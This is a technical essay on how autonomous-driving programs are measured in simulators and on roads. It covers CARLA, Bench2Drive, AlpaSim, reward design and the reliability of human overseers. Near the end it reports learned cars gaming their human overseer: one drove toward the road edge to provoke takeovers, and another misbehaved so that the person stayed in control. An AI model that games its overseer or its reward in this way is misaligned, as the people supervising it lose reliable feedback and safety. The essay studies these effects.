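A run on the Leaderboard continues after a collision, but it ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from the route, the driving program takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, or the route takes too long. It also ends early if the program fails or loses contact with the simulator for 60 seconds.

Straying from the route and standing still most resemble the events that would prompt a takeover, though no one takes over. The limits are also much looser than a safety driver's would be. In Nvidia's simulator, a car could be up to one metre from the centre of the lane, whereas on the Leaderboard it can be up to 30 metres from the route.

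After a takeover on a road, the safety driver usually gets the car past the difficulty and switches the system back on. The Leaderboard instead moves on to the next route and counts the rest of the old one as not completed. A program that gets stuck at a difficult intersection therefore loses almost the whole route if the intersection is at the start, but very little if it is near the end. The four-minute rule for staged situations is closer to a real takeover, because the simulator releases a stuck car, records a penalty and lets the car continue.

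The Leaderboard also reports infractions per kilometre, the inverse of the distance between infractions. Results from the 2020 challenge, in CARLA's *Previous Challenges*, show how far this measure can differ from the driving score:

| | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 24.98 | 13.49 | 8.94 |
| Route completion | 47.0% | 23.2% | 17.5% |
| Vehicle collisions per km | 2.33 | 2.06 | 0.40 |
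| Times blocked per km | 0.94 | 8.59 | 4.69 |

The winner hit a vehicle about every 430 metres, and the third-place program about every 2.5 kilometres. The third-place program still finished far behind because it got stuck about every 210 metres and covered little of each route. Counting every type of infraction and shutdown in the results, it went farthest between events, at about 118 metres, compared with about 97 for the winner and 62 for second place.

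The challenge's summary gives average rates of between 0.95 and 1.7 infractions per kilometre for the top five programs. These seem to be averages per type of event. The results list nine types, and the nine rates for third place add up to 8.5 per kilometre, with an average of 0.95. Anyone who takes the summary's figures for totals will calculate one event every 600 to 1,050 metres, overestimating the distance between events by a factor of nine.

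These totals also count infractions separately when one may have caused the next. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that, on Leaderboard routes, cars driven by a widely used program often commit more infractions after a collision because they fail to recover. A safety driver who prevented the collision would also have prevented those later infractions. In such cases, the program's distance between infractions is shorter than its distance between interventions would be.

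### Bench2Drive and its short routes

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bench2Drive* that driving scores on long routes vary too much to compare programs reliably. The official routes in version 2.0 of the CARLA leaderboard were 7 to 10 kilometres long and full of staged hazards, and every program on the leaderboard at the time scored less than 10 out of 100.

In their example, a car completes 90 percent of a route three times, running zero, one and then two red lights. It scores 90, 63 and 44.1, with a standard deviation of about 19 points. A program that was lucky with one traffic light can therefore rank well above an equally good one. The formula in version 2.1 reduces the spread only slightly, as the same runs would score 90, 64.3 and 50, with a standard deviation of about 17.

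Bench2Drive, which also runs in CARLA, instead uses 220 routes of about 150 metres each. Each route contains one of 44 situations, such as a car cutting in or a parked car's door opening, and each situation appears five times in different places and weather. Running one red light on an otherwise perfect route lowers the average over 220 routes by 0.14 points, compared with 3 points over ten long routes.

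The benchmark also reports a success rate, which is the share of routes that a car finishes in time without any infraction. When the benchmark was introduced in June 2024, programs sometimes ranked differently on success rate than on driving score. VAD had a driving score of 39.4 and a success rate of 10 percent, while TCP-traj had a slightly lower driving score of 36.8 but a success rate of 27 percent. The best program tested, DriveAdapter, had a driving score of 42.9 and a success rate of 31 percent.

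Jia and colleagues also argue that the heavy penalties in the usual driving score encourage overcautious driving. The success rate partly avoids this problem, because a car that waits too long fails the route, just like one that crashes. But unlike the driving score, it counts running a stop sign the same as hitting a pedestrian.

The short routes make comparisons fairer but are a poor measure of uninterrupted driving. If failures occurred at a constant rate, completing 31 percent of 150-metre routes would mean about 127 metres between failures. That figure would apply only to roads with a staged hazard every 150 metres. Each route also starts the car afresh, so the test can't show whether small errors build up over an hour, or whether the car can recover from a mistake and keep driving.

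### Hours without intervention on an empty road

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) reports a far longer period without intervention. Kieto trained a small neural network on about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot. The network receives camera images, laser measurements, the car's speed and a list of points along the lane ahead, and it sets the throttle, brake and steering 20 times a second. According to the paper, the network drove for hours on familiar and unfamiliar routes, with no collisions and no human intervention.

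At that rate, the network makes 72,000 consecutive decisions in an hour, each affecting its next input. A program that copies an expert can easily fail under these conditions, because a small error takes it to a position the expert was never in, where it may make a larger error. Hours of driving are therefore evidence that the network can at least follow a lane without permanently drifting off.

But the car drove with no other vehicles or pedestrians on the road, so it could not commit two of the five infractions in the 2017 test, hitting a car and hitting a pedestrian. Leaving those two out of the 2017 results would by itself raise the imitation program's distance between infractions from 1.3 to 3.4 kilometres in familiar conditions. The autopilot that supplied the training data also ignored traffic lights and signs.

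The network also had help that a real car would not get. The points along the lane came from the simulator's own map and the car's exact position. During training, the software drew these points into the camera images, so the network could see its route marked on the road. Its success in a town it had never seen is less impressive because the same kind of help was available there. Kieto acknowledges that only further tests, for instance without these points, could show how much the network depends on them.

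Kieto also gives no number to compare with other results. Kieto did not log the runs as a benchmark and calls the result an observation, not a measurement. Readers can't calculate a mean time between interventions from the claim without the total time, the distance or a fixed set of routes. The paper proposes a proper test that would count collisions, off-road events and interventions over several sets of routes, but Kieto had not run it.

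A car can make mistakes during a run with no human intervention. Kieto also saw the car leave its lane or the road and then steer itself back. The 2017 rules could have counted this as an infraction, and a safety driver on a real street would probably have taken over before the car could recover. According to Kieto, an earlier version of the network, trained on only about seven minutes of driving, crashed in roughly one run in ten.

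### AlpaSim and the question of fault

Artists created CARLA's towns. AlpaSim, which Nvidia released in 2025, reconstructs real scenes from recordings and generates the view from wherever the tested car goes. Results from either kind of simulator may not carry over to real roads.

A competition in 2026 used AlpaSim to rank driving programs. *Lao Siji* (2026), which describes one of the entries, gives the scoring rule. A program scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 metres sideways from the route. Otherwise its score depends on its progress compared with the car in the original recording:

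scene score = progress ÷ 0.8, up to a maximum of 1

A car that covers 80 percent of the recorded distance gets full marks, and one that covers 40 percent gets half. This scoring is much stricter than CARLA's driving score, where a car can hit several vehicles and still earn points for arriving. For the final ranking, the organisers estimated each program's ability using item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing.

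AlpaSim also assigns fault for collisions, which CARLA's count does not. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the tested car is at fault if the impact is at its front or side, but not if another car hits it from behind. This exception makes sense because the other road users in the competition repeat their recorded movements, so a car following behind can't brake when the tested car slows down more than the original driver did.

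The exception can also hide dangerous driving. For one of the entries, described in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) added a simple braking rule to their network. The car brakes when a camera detects an obstacle in its path and it would otherwise have to slow down too sharply. They ran the program twice with the rule and twice without it in 150 scenes. With the rule, the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 34 to 11, and the average score rose from 0.517 to 0.599.

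In the first set of runs, however, another car hit the tested car from behind in 25 scenes, up from 15. These collisions stop the car's progress but don't set the score to zero. Hiratsuka and colleagues note that such abrupt braking would be dangerous in traffic. They also tuned the braking rule on the same 150 scenes, so the improvement may be smaller in new ones.

The apparent size of the improvement depends on which collisions are counted. In the first set of runs, the number of scenes with an at-fault collision, an off-road event or a sideways exit fell from 69 to 50, or by 28 percent, assuming that no scene had two kinds of failure. With rear-end collisions included, it fell from 84 to 75, or by 11 percent. The number of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 22 to 27, possibly because a car that avoids an early crash drives further and has more time to make another mistake.

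*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports AlpaSim results for at-fault events alone and for all events. Its program had a close encounter in 41 percent of cases but was at fault in only 11 percent, so the at-fault results leave out nearly three quarters of its close encounters. Its overall AlpaSim score was 0.37 when only at-fault events counted and 0.16 when all events did. Nvidia's program Alpamayo-1.5 had the same at-fault rate but higher scores, 0.45 and 0.23. According to the paper, the score should not be read without the car's progress and the separate safety results.

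The competition score awards marks for progress and takes them all away after certain faults, so it doesn't measure the distance between incidents. But the simulator does record something close to a distance without intervention. According to *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026), the part of a run that counts ends at the first collision of any type, the first time the car leaves the road, or when it strays too far from its route. Unlike in CARLA, what the car does after a crash therefore can't add to its distance or its number of faults. An analyst could divide the total distance driven in all scenes by the number of scenes that ended in one of these ways. But the scenes are short extracts from recorded drives, so the result would depend heavily on which extracts the testers chose.

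### How many crashes a reward function accepts

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximise a reward, so the reward function determines how much a crash counts against progress. The 2017 CARLA reward gives about one point for each metre of progress towards the destination and subtracts 0.00002 points for each unit of collision damage. About 50,000 units of damage therefore cancel out one metre of progress.

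Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether such reward functions agree with human preferences. They reviewed 19 publications and examined ten in detail. Nine of the ten, including the one with the CARLA reward, gave enough information for a calculation. They compared a car that drives halfway to its destination and then crashes with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine functions gave the higher reward to the car that crashed.

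They then calculated how many kilometres per collision each function demands before driving becomes better than staying parked. For this they needed the probability of a successful trip, p, at which the two options have the same value:

kilometres per collision = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

Suppose a car earns 10 points for completing a 10-kilometre trip, scores minus 90 for a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and earns nothing for staying parked. Driving and parking then score equally if the car completes nine trips for every crash, or 95 kilometres per collision including the half trip. By this reward, a car that averages more than that is worth putting on the road.

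Realistic safety requires very large penalties. To demand 100,000 kilometres per collision on the same trips, the designer would have to score a crash at about minus 100,000 points, which is ten thousand times the reward for a successful trip in magnitude.

None of the nine functions came close to this. Knox and colleagues found that none required safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Under even the strictest function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still be rated acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where ordinary safety standards don't apply, but they do apply to the other eight.

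Designers have a practical reason to keep the penalty low. If it is large, a program that crashes often early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting with a better program or raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves, so that the final reward still reflects how much risk people accept. In practice, all eight teams that described their method had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the program drove satisfactorily, which doesn't ensure that the reward gives safety the right weight.

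CARLA's driving score is also a weak reward because it can't fall below zero, so a car that drives can never score lower than one that stays parked, however many times it crashes. Under version 2.1, a car that hits another vehicle halfway along its route and goes no further scores 29.4, while a car that never moves scores zero. The AlpaSim competition gives both cars zero. This matters little when ranking programs that all have to drive, but it makes both scores poor guides to whether a car should be on the road.

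## What the measures assume about the overseer

The distance a car drives without intervention depends partly on the car and partly on the overseer who decides when to interrupt it. Anyone who reads the figure as a measure of the car alone is relying on five assumptions:

- The overseer notices every dangerous failure.
- The overseer acts in time.
- The overseer applies the same threshold throughout.
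- The overseer seldom intervenes needlessly.
- Taking over doesn't cause danger of its own.

People do not fully meet any of them. A simple model shows how much this can distort the result.

### A strict and a lax overseer

Suppose a car makes h dangerous failures per 1,000 km, meaning failures that would end badly if nobody stepped in. The overseer catches a share s of these failures and also intervenes f times per 1,000 km when there was no need. Then:

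- interventions per 1,000 km = hs + f
- uncaught failures per 1,000 km = h(1 − s)

The table applies this to two overseers of the same car, which makes 10 dangerous failures per 1,000 km. The numbers are invented.

| | Strict overseer | Lax overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures caught (s) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Needless interventions per 1,000 km (f) | 10 | 2 |
| Interventions per 1,000 km | 19.5 | 9 |
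| Distance between interventions | 51 km | 111 km |
| Uncaught failures per 1,000 km | 0.5 | 3 |

Although the car is the same, the mean distance between interventions (MDBI) more than doubles with the lax overseer, and uncaught failures rise sixfold.

The model also shows how a worse car can appear better. A car with 20 dangerous failures per 1,000 km and the lax overseer would average about 63 km between interventions, compared with 51 km for the better car with the strict overseer, but it would have 12 times as many uncaught failures.

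Needless interventions limit how much progress the measure can show. If the strict overseer's car improved until it made no dangerous failures, the 10 needless interventions would remain, and the MDBI would never exceed 100 km. When the overseer catches every dangerous failure and never intervenes needlessly, the measure depends only on the car's failure rate, and the MDBI is 1,000 ÷ h.

A log of interventions gives the sum hs + f, but not h, s or f individually. An analyst needs separate evidence about the overseer to learn more about the car.

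### Noticing a failure and reacting in time

From 2015 to 2017, companies testing in California reported how long their drivers took to react at a disengagement. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) cites three analyses of these reports, which found average reaction times of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds. These fall between the average braking reaction times of car drivers (1.13 seconds) and motorcyclists (0.60 seconds). At 50 km/h, a car travels about 12 metres in 0.85 seconds.

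The figure measures only how fast a trained person responds to an alarm. Under the state's definition, the clock started when the car alerted the driver to a technology failure and stopped when the driver had manual control. The figure leaves out the time needed to notice a failure that the car has not detected, which is the kind of failure that most needs a safety driver. Drivers started about half of the disengagements in a sample that Waymo reported for 2014 to 2016, and for many of those there may have been no alert from which to start the clock.

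The average could also hide a few very slow reactions. If 95 takeovers out of 100 took 0.7 seconds and the other five took 3.7 seconds, the average would still be 0.85 seconds. In each slow case, a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 50 metres before the driver had control.

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a car in a simulator while a person watched and could take over at any time. Their method, HACO, penalises the car for the action that triggered a takeover. The researchers found that the takeover usually came at a slightly different moment from the mistake, so the penalty could fall on a later action that was already correcting the mistake. When they gave every takeover the same penalty, the trained car never left its starting point. They attributed this to mistimed interventions, and solved it by making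 the penalty depend on how much the car's action differed from the person's.

Quick reactions don't help an overseer who isn't watching. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Supervising a good self-driving car is a similar task, because long periods pass between the events that matter.

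Experience with a system can also reduce attention. In a study published in 2020 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, volunteers drove cars with driver-assistance features. Those whose cars could also steer within the lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention after a month as at the start. The volunteers were few and were ordinary drivers, so the result may not apply to trained safety drivers.

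The best-known failure of a safety driver happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but that the software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and looked up about one second before impact.

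The investigators named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its safety drivers poorly and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

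Until the last second, that drive was adding to Uber's time and distance without intervention. Both increased in the same way whether a driver was looking at a phone or was watching closely and saw no reason to act.

### Why a better car can have a worse overseer

Frequent failures keep a car's overseer alert. As the car improves, the overseer gets less practice at taking over and has less reason to expect trouble. Song and colleagues report that researchers expected the reaction times in California to lengthen as test drivers became more comfortable with the cars. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the same effect in an analysis of the state's first reports, which found that drivers who lacked trust in the car took over sooner.

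In the model, this can cancel out an improvement in the car. Suppose engineers reduce dangerous failures from 10 to 2 per 1,000 km. The overseer grows used to the better car, so the share of failures caught drops from 0.95 to 0.70, and needless interventions drop from 10 to 2 per 1,000 km. Interventions now total 3.4 per 1,000 km, and the MDBI rises from 51 to 294 km. But uncaught failures rise from 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 km, so driving the car under supervision has become slightly more dangerous.

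For supervised driving to remain as safe as before, the overseer of the improved car would have to catch at least 75 percent of its failures. If the car failed only once per 1,000 km, catching half would be enough. A large improvement in the car can therefore make up for a good deal of inattention, but the MDBI doesn't show whether it has.

The improvement would matter more if the company removed the safety driver. No one would then catch the failures, so the new car would have 2 uncaught failures per 1,000 km, compared with 10 for the old car. That is still more than three times the 0.6 that went uncaught under supervision. A good safety record with a safety driver on board therefore doesn't show that the car would be as safe without one, even if the driver seldom had to intervene.

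A car that drives badly can also tire its overseer. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, had people supervise simulated cars that were learning to drive by four different methods, and asked how tiring each one was. On a scale where 5 meant the most relaxed, the scores ranged from 2.3 for HACO to 4.7 for the team's own method. The participants disliked cars that jittered or made sudden, unexpected moves. When the team added randomness to their own method in CARLA, people had to drive almost twice as many steps and said it was hard to respond when the car suddenly headed for the side of the road.

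An overseer may therefore pay poor attention early in a car's development because of exhaustion, and later because of trust in the car. Peng and colleagues kept their sessions to an hour and gave participants at least three hours' rest afterwards. They state that their method assumes an overseer who is available and attentive throughout. Their experiments can't show how well people supervise a nearly perfect car over a full working day.

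### Needless interventions and changing thresholds

Californian data suggest that many takeovers are precautionary. Ward cites an analysis of reports up to 2020 in which test drivers started 80 percent of disengagements, because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or they didn't trust the car enough. In another analysis of the state's reports, cited by Song and colleagues, people started only 25 percent. The human share of the count can therefore vary widely, but the two studies used different samples, so the gap doesn't prove that drivers became more nervous.

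Some precautionary takeovers prevent a crash, but the written reports seldom show which ones. Ward examined 6,584 disengagements from 2023 and found only 312 different descriptions, or one for every 21 reports. In one company's standard text, the safety driver had judged the vehicle to be "too close to road/lane boundary". The text doesn't give the distance, so a reader can't check whether another driver would have made the same judgement.

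Ward also describes a study of reports up to 2019, in which disengagements started by the cars tended to decline as the cars gained experience, while the rate of manual ones remained high. The study attributed this high rate to a continuing lack of trust. In the model's terms, this would mean that failures fell but needless interventions didn't, so the overall distance between interventions understated the progress. But the same pattern would appear if drivers kept finding real faults that the cars could not detect.

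Changes in an overseer's threshold can look like changes in the car. If the strict overseer in the table became the lax one over a year, the company could report that its MDBI had more than doubled even though its software had not improved. Keeping the same safety driver, as Paz and colleagues did in San Diego, removes differences between people, but one person's standards can still shift as that person gets used to the car.

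The measures also depend on when the overseer hands back control. *AURA* (2026) studies a system that shares control with a remote human operator in city navigation. Across 29 recorded scenarios, it compared takeovers of 0.2 seconds, the length used in its basic calculation, with takeovers of one, two and three seconds. When takeovers were longer, there were fewer of them, but the human was in control for more time. An overseer who is slow to hand back control can therefore improve the system's takeover count while doing more of the driving.

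The threshold for intervening also depends on the instructions people are given. Peng and colleagues encouraged participants to take over if the car seemed to be in danger, was breaking a traffic rule, or did something they would not have done themselves. They also advised participants to keep full control for the first one or two drives. These instructions are sensible for teaching a car to drive like a person, but the resulting intervention rate measures how much the car's driving differs from the participant's as well as how dangerous it is.

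### When taking over causes danger

A takeover replaces one driver with another in the middle of a situation, and the new driver may not be ready. Xu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety*, simulated motorway traffic passing through construction sites, where some cars' automated systems had to hand control to their drivers. In their model, the driver's performance drops at the moment of takeover and then recovers at a steady rate:

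performance after t seconds = the smaller of 1 and (starting performance + recovery rate × t)

For example, a driver who starts at 0.6 and regains 0.05 per second needs eight seconds to return to full performance. At 100 km/h, the car covers more than 220 metres in that time. A driver who was paying attention all along may start at 1 and need no time to recover.

If the driver doesn't respond within a fixed period, for example 10 seconds, the simulated car brakes to a stop. Xu and colleagues took the probability of this, between 7.7 and 16.2 percent, from earlier research. They found that late or inadequate takeovers can easily create new conflicts with other traffic. A larger share of automated cars reduced conflicts involving a single vehicle but made those involving several vehicles more likely. These results describe ordinary drivers who weren't necessarily watching the road, and they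 depend on the model's assumptions about how people recover.

Even an attentive person can overcorrect. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) give the example of pilots, who can overcorrect repeatedly while trying to steady an aircraft and set off growing oscillations. They also note that switching between two drivers can make a vehicle unstable even if it would be stable under either driver alone.

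Crash records don't easily show whether a takeover caused a crash or came too late to prevent it. Song and colleagues studied 168 Californian crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself until the collision or until a disengagement shortly before it. A disengagement occurred in 24 percent of them, and the next event after a disengagement was a collision 68 percent of the time. Drivers may have caused some of these collisions by taking over, but they may also have reacted correctly to crashes that were already unavoidable.

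Adding this risk to the model means adding a share c of interventions that create a new danger:

dangerous events per 1,000 km = h(1 − s) + c(hs + f)

The strict overseer intervenes more often and so has more chances to do harm. With the numbers in the table, it is still the safer of the two unless c is above about 0.24, meaning that nearly one takeover in four creates a danger. In the early Californian data that Song and colleagues cite, fewer than one disengagement in a hundred led to a crash. Crashes are only some of the dangers a takeover can create, but the low rate suggests that in ordinary testing it is better to intervene too often than too seldom.

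Peng and colleagues derive a formula with the same structure for a car learning under supervision. They show that the share of moments at which something undesired happens is at most κ + εψ. Here κ is the share of moments at which the car does something undesired and the overseer fails to step in, ε is the overseer's error rate while driving, and ψ is the share of time the overseer drives. The full result sums this bound over a drive and gives later moments less weight.

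Suppose the overseer misses a failure at 0.1 percent of moments, drives 37 percent of the time, and makes a mistake at 1 percent of the moments spent driving. The limit is then 0.47 percent. If the car improves and the overseer drives only 10 percent of the time, the limit falls to 0.2 percent. It can't fall below the 0.1 percent from missed failures, however rarely the overseer intervenes. That part will grow if the overseer's attention declines as the car improves. The proof assumes the error rates rather than estimating them for real people.

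### Fixed rules, expert programs and people in simulators

A fixed rule is the most consistent overseer because it never changes and isn't affected by fatigue. Distances between interventions under Nvidia's one-metre rule can therefore be compared fairly across driving programs, but only as a measure of lane-keeping.

Some training methods instead choose the driver at random. In DAgger, a widely used method for teaching a program to imitate an expert, a weighted coin toss at each step determines whether the expert or the learner controls the car. In their comparison, Kelly and colleagues gave the expert 85 percent of the steps in the first round and reduced this by 15 percent after each round, which leaves about 44 percent in the fifth. The expert's share falls because the researchers chose that schedule, so the decline can't be evidence that the car has improved.

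The constant switching also made it harder for a human expert to drive well. Kelly and colleagues suspect that people experienced it as a delay in the steering and made worse corrections as a result. In their method, HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over and keeps control until handing it back. They tested it on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between parked cars about 30 metres apart. The car learned faster and more reliably than with the coin toss.

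They also used the interventions to estimate where the car was likely to fail. The driving program consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers measured doubt by how much the networks disagreed. They recorded the doubt each time the person took over and used the average from the last quarter of interventions as a threshold. In simulation, the trained car had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from positions below this threshold and 7.5 when it started from positions above it. It also left the road about 20 times as often when it started above the threshold.

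This is good evidence that the takeovers contained information about danger, since random interventions would not have produced a useful threshold. But the threshold reflects one person's idea of safety. Kelly and colleagues define safe positions as those the human expert judges safe, and they warn that the method is unsuitable where people can't recognise and react to danger quickly.

An automatic overseer can also ask for help according to a rule about the learner. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) compares two such rules in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator, on a short road with a curve at each end. After 2,000 training steps under the new rule, the car asked an expert for help only near traffic cones and a roadblock, and after 4,000 it needed no help. Under an older rule, which responds to the car's uncertainty, it still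 asked often on the straight section. Each car learned under its own rule, so the two may have differed in skill by then. But a car can also be uncertain while driving well, and the older rule then produces an intervention that a person would not have made.

Researchers sometimes train another neural network to stand in for the human overseer, as in some of the experiments in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025). They can then repeat a test many times with an overseer that doesn't tire. Because people do tire, the results are weak evidence of how they would behave in that role.

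The results vary widely when people are at the controls. In the HACO experiments, a person sat at a steering wheel and supervised a car in MetaDrive for about 50 minutes, or 30,000 steps. The person drove for an average of 8,316 steps, nearly 28 percent of the total. After training, the car completed 83 percent of its test drives without help.

Peng and colleagues later tested HACO and three other methods in the same simulator, with participants using a keyboard. One of the others, intervention weighted regression (IWR), gives extra weight to what the person did during takeovers. Their own method, proxy value propagation, assigns a high value to the person's actions and a low value to the actions the person overruled, then spreads these values to the rest of the driving.

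| Method | Share of steps driven by the person | Crashes during training | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Later test drives completed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 76% | 56 | 1.1 | 4.5% |
| IWR | 79% | 52 | 1.2 | 46.5% |
| HACO | 48% | 130 | 3.3 | 13.9% |
| Proxy value propagation | 37% | 77 | 1.9 | 85.7% |

HACO did far worse here than in its own paper. The person drove 48 percent of the time instead of 28, there were 130 crashes instead of about 30, and the trained car completed 14 percent of its test drives instead of 83. The two results give very different impressions of the method, but the controls, the people and the length of training all differed, and this was apparently a single run, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to the overseer.

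The table also shows that the intervention rate is a poor guide to danger during training. People intervened more with HACO than with proxy value propagation, yet the car also crashed more often with HACO. With HG-DAgger and IWR, people drove more than three quarters of the time, and the car had the fewest crashes per step. Even when a person did all the driving, the simulated car crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps, or 1.3 times per 1,000.

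Like Nvidia's 98 percent, these shares of time can't be converted into a number of takeovers. In the HACO experiment, the person's 14 minutes of driving could have been about 416 takeovers of two seconds each or 83 of ten seconds each.

The mix of training data can be misleading in the same way. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026), which describes a program trained through human interventions in CARLA, reports that about one in five training samples involved an intervention. This was the ratio after the researchers artificially expanded the data, so it doesn't show how often anyone took over.

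More recent work tries to relieve the human overseer. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a robot-learning system in which a trained program decides when to step in, what correction to make and when to return control, with a person as backup. Both the program and the person can therefore intervene. A team that reported only the person's interventions could claim very long periods without intervention even if the program corrected the robot constantly.

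### When a simulated crash harms nobody

A person who misses a failure in a simulator loses only the current run. The participants in Peng and colleagues' experiments were five students in their twenties who had driving licences and experience of video games. They let an average of 77 crashes happen during roughly an hour of training with the most successful method, whereas a test on a real road would have ended after the first crash.

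The absence of danger could raise or lower the overseer's threshold for intervening. People may wait longer before stepping in because they are curious whether the car will recover on its own, which would lower both the number of needless interventions and the share of failures caught. They may also intervene over small imperfections, since a sudden takeover can't injure anyone. None of these experiments had the same people supervise the same program in a simulator and on a road, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

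A safety driver feels the car brake and can look around, whereas someone overseeing a simulated car with a keyboard and a screen sees only what the simulator displays. Intervention rates from simulators are therefore useful for comparing training methods under the same conditions, but not for predicting how often a safety driver would have to take over.

As a compromise, Kelly and colleagues used a real car on a real road but simulated the parked cars it had to avoid. The expert saw these obstacles on a display and took over with a second steering wheel and set of pedals, while a separate safety driver watched for real dangers. Hitting an obstacle did no damage, but the car moved and responded like any other.

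In the final tests, the car trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. The car trained with the coin toss had one collision and left the road once, and a car trained only to copy recorded driving had one collision and left the road six times. The published rates imply that each car drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues caution that there was too little data for firm conclusions. They also had to stop some runs because pedestrians or other vehicles entered the area. A log for this car would need separate entries for the expert and the safety driver, because the expert intervened to teach the car and the safety driver intervened to protect people.

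When crashes are harmless, researchers can also measure the overseer. They can count the crashes that happen while nobody intervenes to find how many failures the person missed. And they can save the state at each takeover and let the car continue from there without help, to find how many interventions were needless. With these two counts, they could estimate all three numbers in the model instead of only their combined effect on the intervention rate.

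Some teams have moved this kind of training onto real vehicles. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined proxy value propagation with a method that estimates how uncertain its predictions are, and used the combination on an unmanned ground vehicle as well as in MetaDrive. At the start of training, the program acts randomly and the human does most of the driving, so distance without intervention measured then mainly reflects the stage of training.

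### Distance without intervention as a training reward

*Learning to Drive in a Day*, a paper from Wayve, used distance without intervention to train a car. The program received a reward for forward speed, and the run ended when the safety driver took over, so the program could earn more only by driving further without intervention. It needed no map and no rule about staying in the centre of the lane. As a safeguard, the run also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h.

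This worked for following a lane on a quiet private road. One version of the program, which learned directly from camera images, needed 35 training runs totalling 299 metres. Another, which first compressed the images into a simpler description, needed 11 runs totalling 196 metres, and learned to drive the whole 250-metre road in 15 minutes. Training runs therefore averaged only about 9 metres for the first version and 18 for the second, so the program got frequent, immediate feedback on its mistakes.

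That information becomes rarer as the car improves, which the researchers acknowledge is a weakness. A car that needs help every 10 metres gets 100 corrections per kilometre, but one that needs help every 1,000 km would have to drive that far to learn from a single takeover. The reward is therefore most useful early in training and least useful for the rare failures that matter most for safety.

The program also didn't maximise distance in quite the way the description suggests. Like most reinforcement learning programs, it gave less weight to later rewards, in this case 10 percent less for each further step. At a constant speed, the value of a run that ends after n steps is:

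value = reward per step × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

A run of 10 steps is worth about 6.5 times the reward per step, a run of 50 steps about 9.95 times, and an endless run exactly 10 times. A takeover after 50 steps therefore made a run worth only about 0.5% less than one with no takeover. Such a measure is enough for lane-keeping, where a bad steering command soon leads to trouble, but it would be a poor way to learn that choosing the wrong lane now will cause a problem at the next junction.

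The reward doesn't depend on reaching a destination either. The Wayve team points out that a car rewarded only for continuing to drive could learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain. It would then drive a long way without intervention but might never reach its passenger's destination.

Training against human interventions can also teach the car to exploit its overseer. HACO normally penalises the car for causing takeovers. When Li, Peng and Zhou removed this penalty, the car learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, because the person would then take over and drive well, which the program counted as a success. In early experiments, Peng and colleagues rewarded every moment of human driving, and the car misbehaved continually so that the person would always be in control.

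A system that learns from an overseer picks up the overseer's habits, even if it doesn't game the measure. People in the HACO experiments usually intervened by slowing the car down, and the trained car drove slowly and gave way too often at intersections. This probably helped it avoid interventions, but it might have inconvenienced other road users.

*UniIntervene++* describes a method called RLIF, which treats only the start of a takeover as a penalty. The person's corrections no longer have to be nearly perfect, because the program doesn't simply copy them. But the timing of the intervention matters more, since a needless takeover penalises good driving and a failure the person misses goes unpenalised.

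In the model, the car receives 19.5 penalties per 1,000 km under the strict overseer, of which 9.5 are deserved and 10 are not, and 0.5 dangerous failures go unpenalized. Under the lax overseer, 7 of the 9 penalties are deserved, but 3 dangerous failures go unpenalized, so nothing discourages them.

The limited evidence favours strictness in training. The Wayve team ended each simulator run as soon as the car left its lane, and found that ending runs early led to better driving. Li, Peng and Zhou asked people to intervene either often and briefly or seldom and for longer. The car trained with frequent interventions completed 83 percent of its test drives, compared with 40 percent for the other, although the second result came from a single experiment. A team that wanted a car to drive well would therefore accept a short distance between interventions during training, and would need a separate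 test to measure how well it drives.

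## Whether simulator results carry over to real roads

A tenfold increase in the distance a car drives between simulated faults shows that it will also need less help on real roads only if four conditions hold. The simulated sensor images have to resemble real ones in every respect that matters to the driving program. Other road users have to behave roughly as people do, and difficult situations have to come up about as often as on real roads. The simulator also has to log a fault when a safety driver would have intervened.

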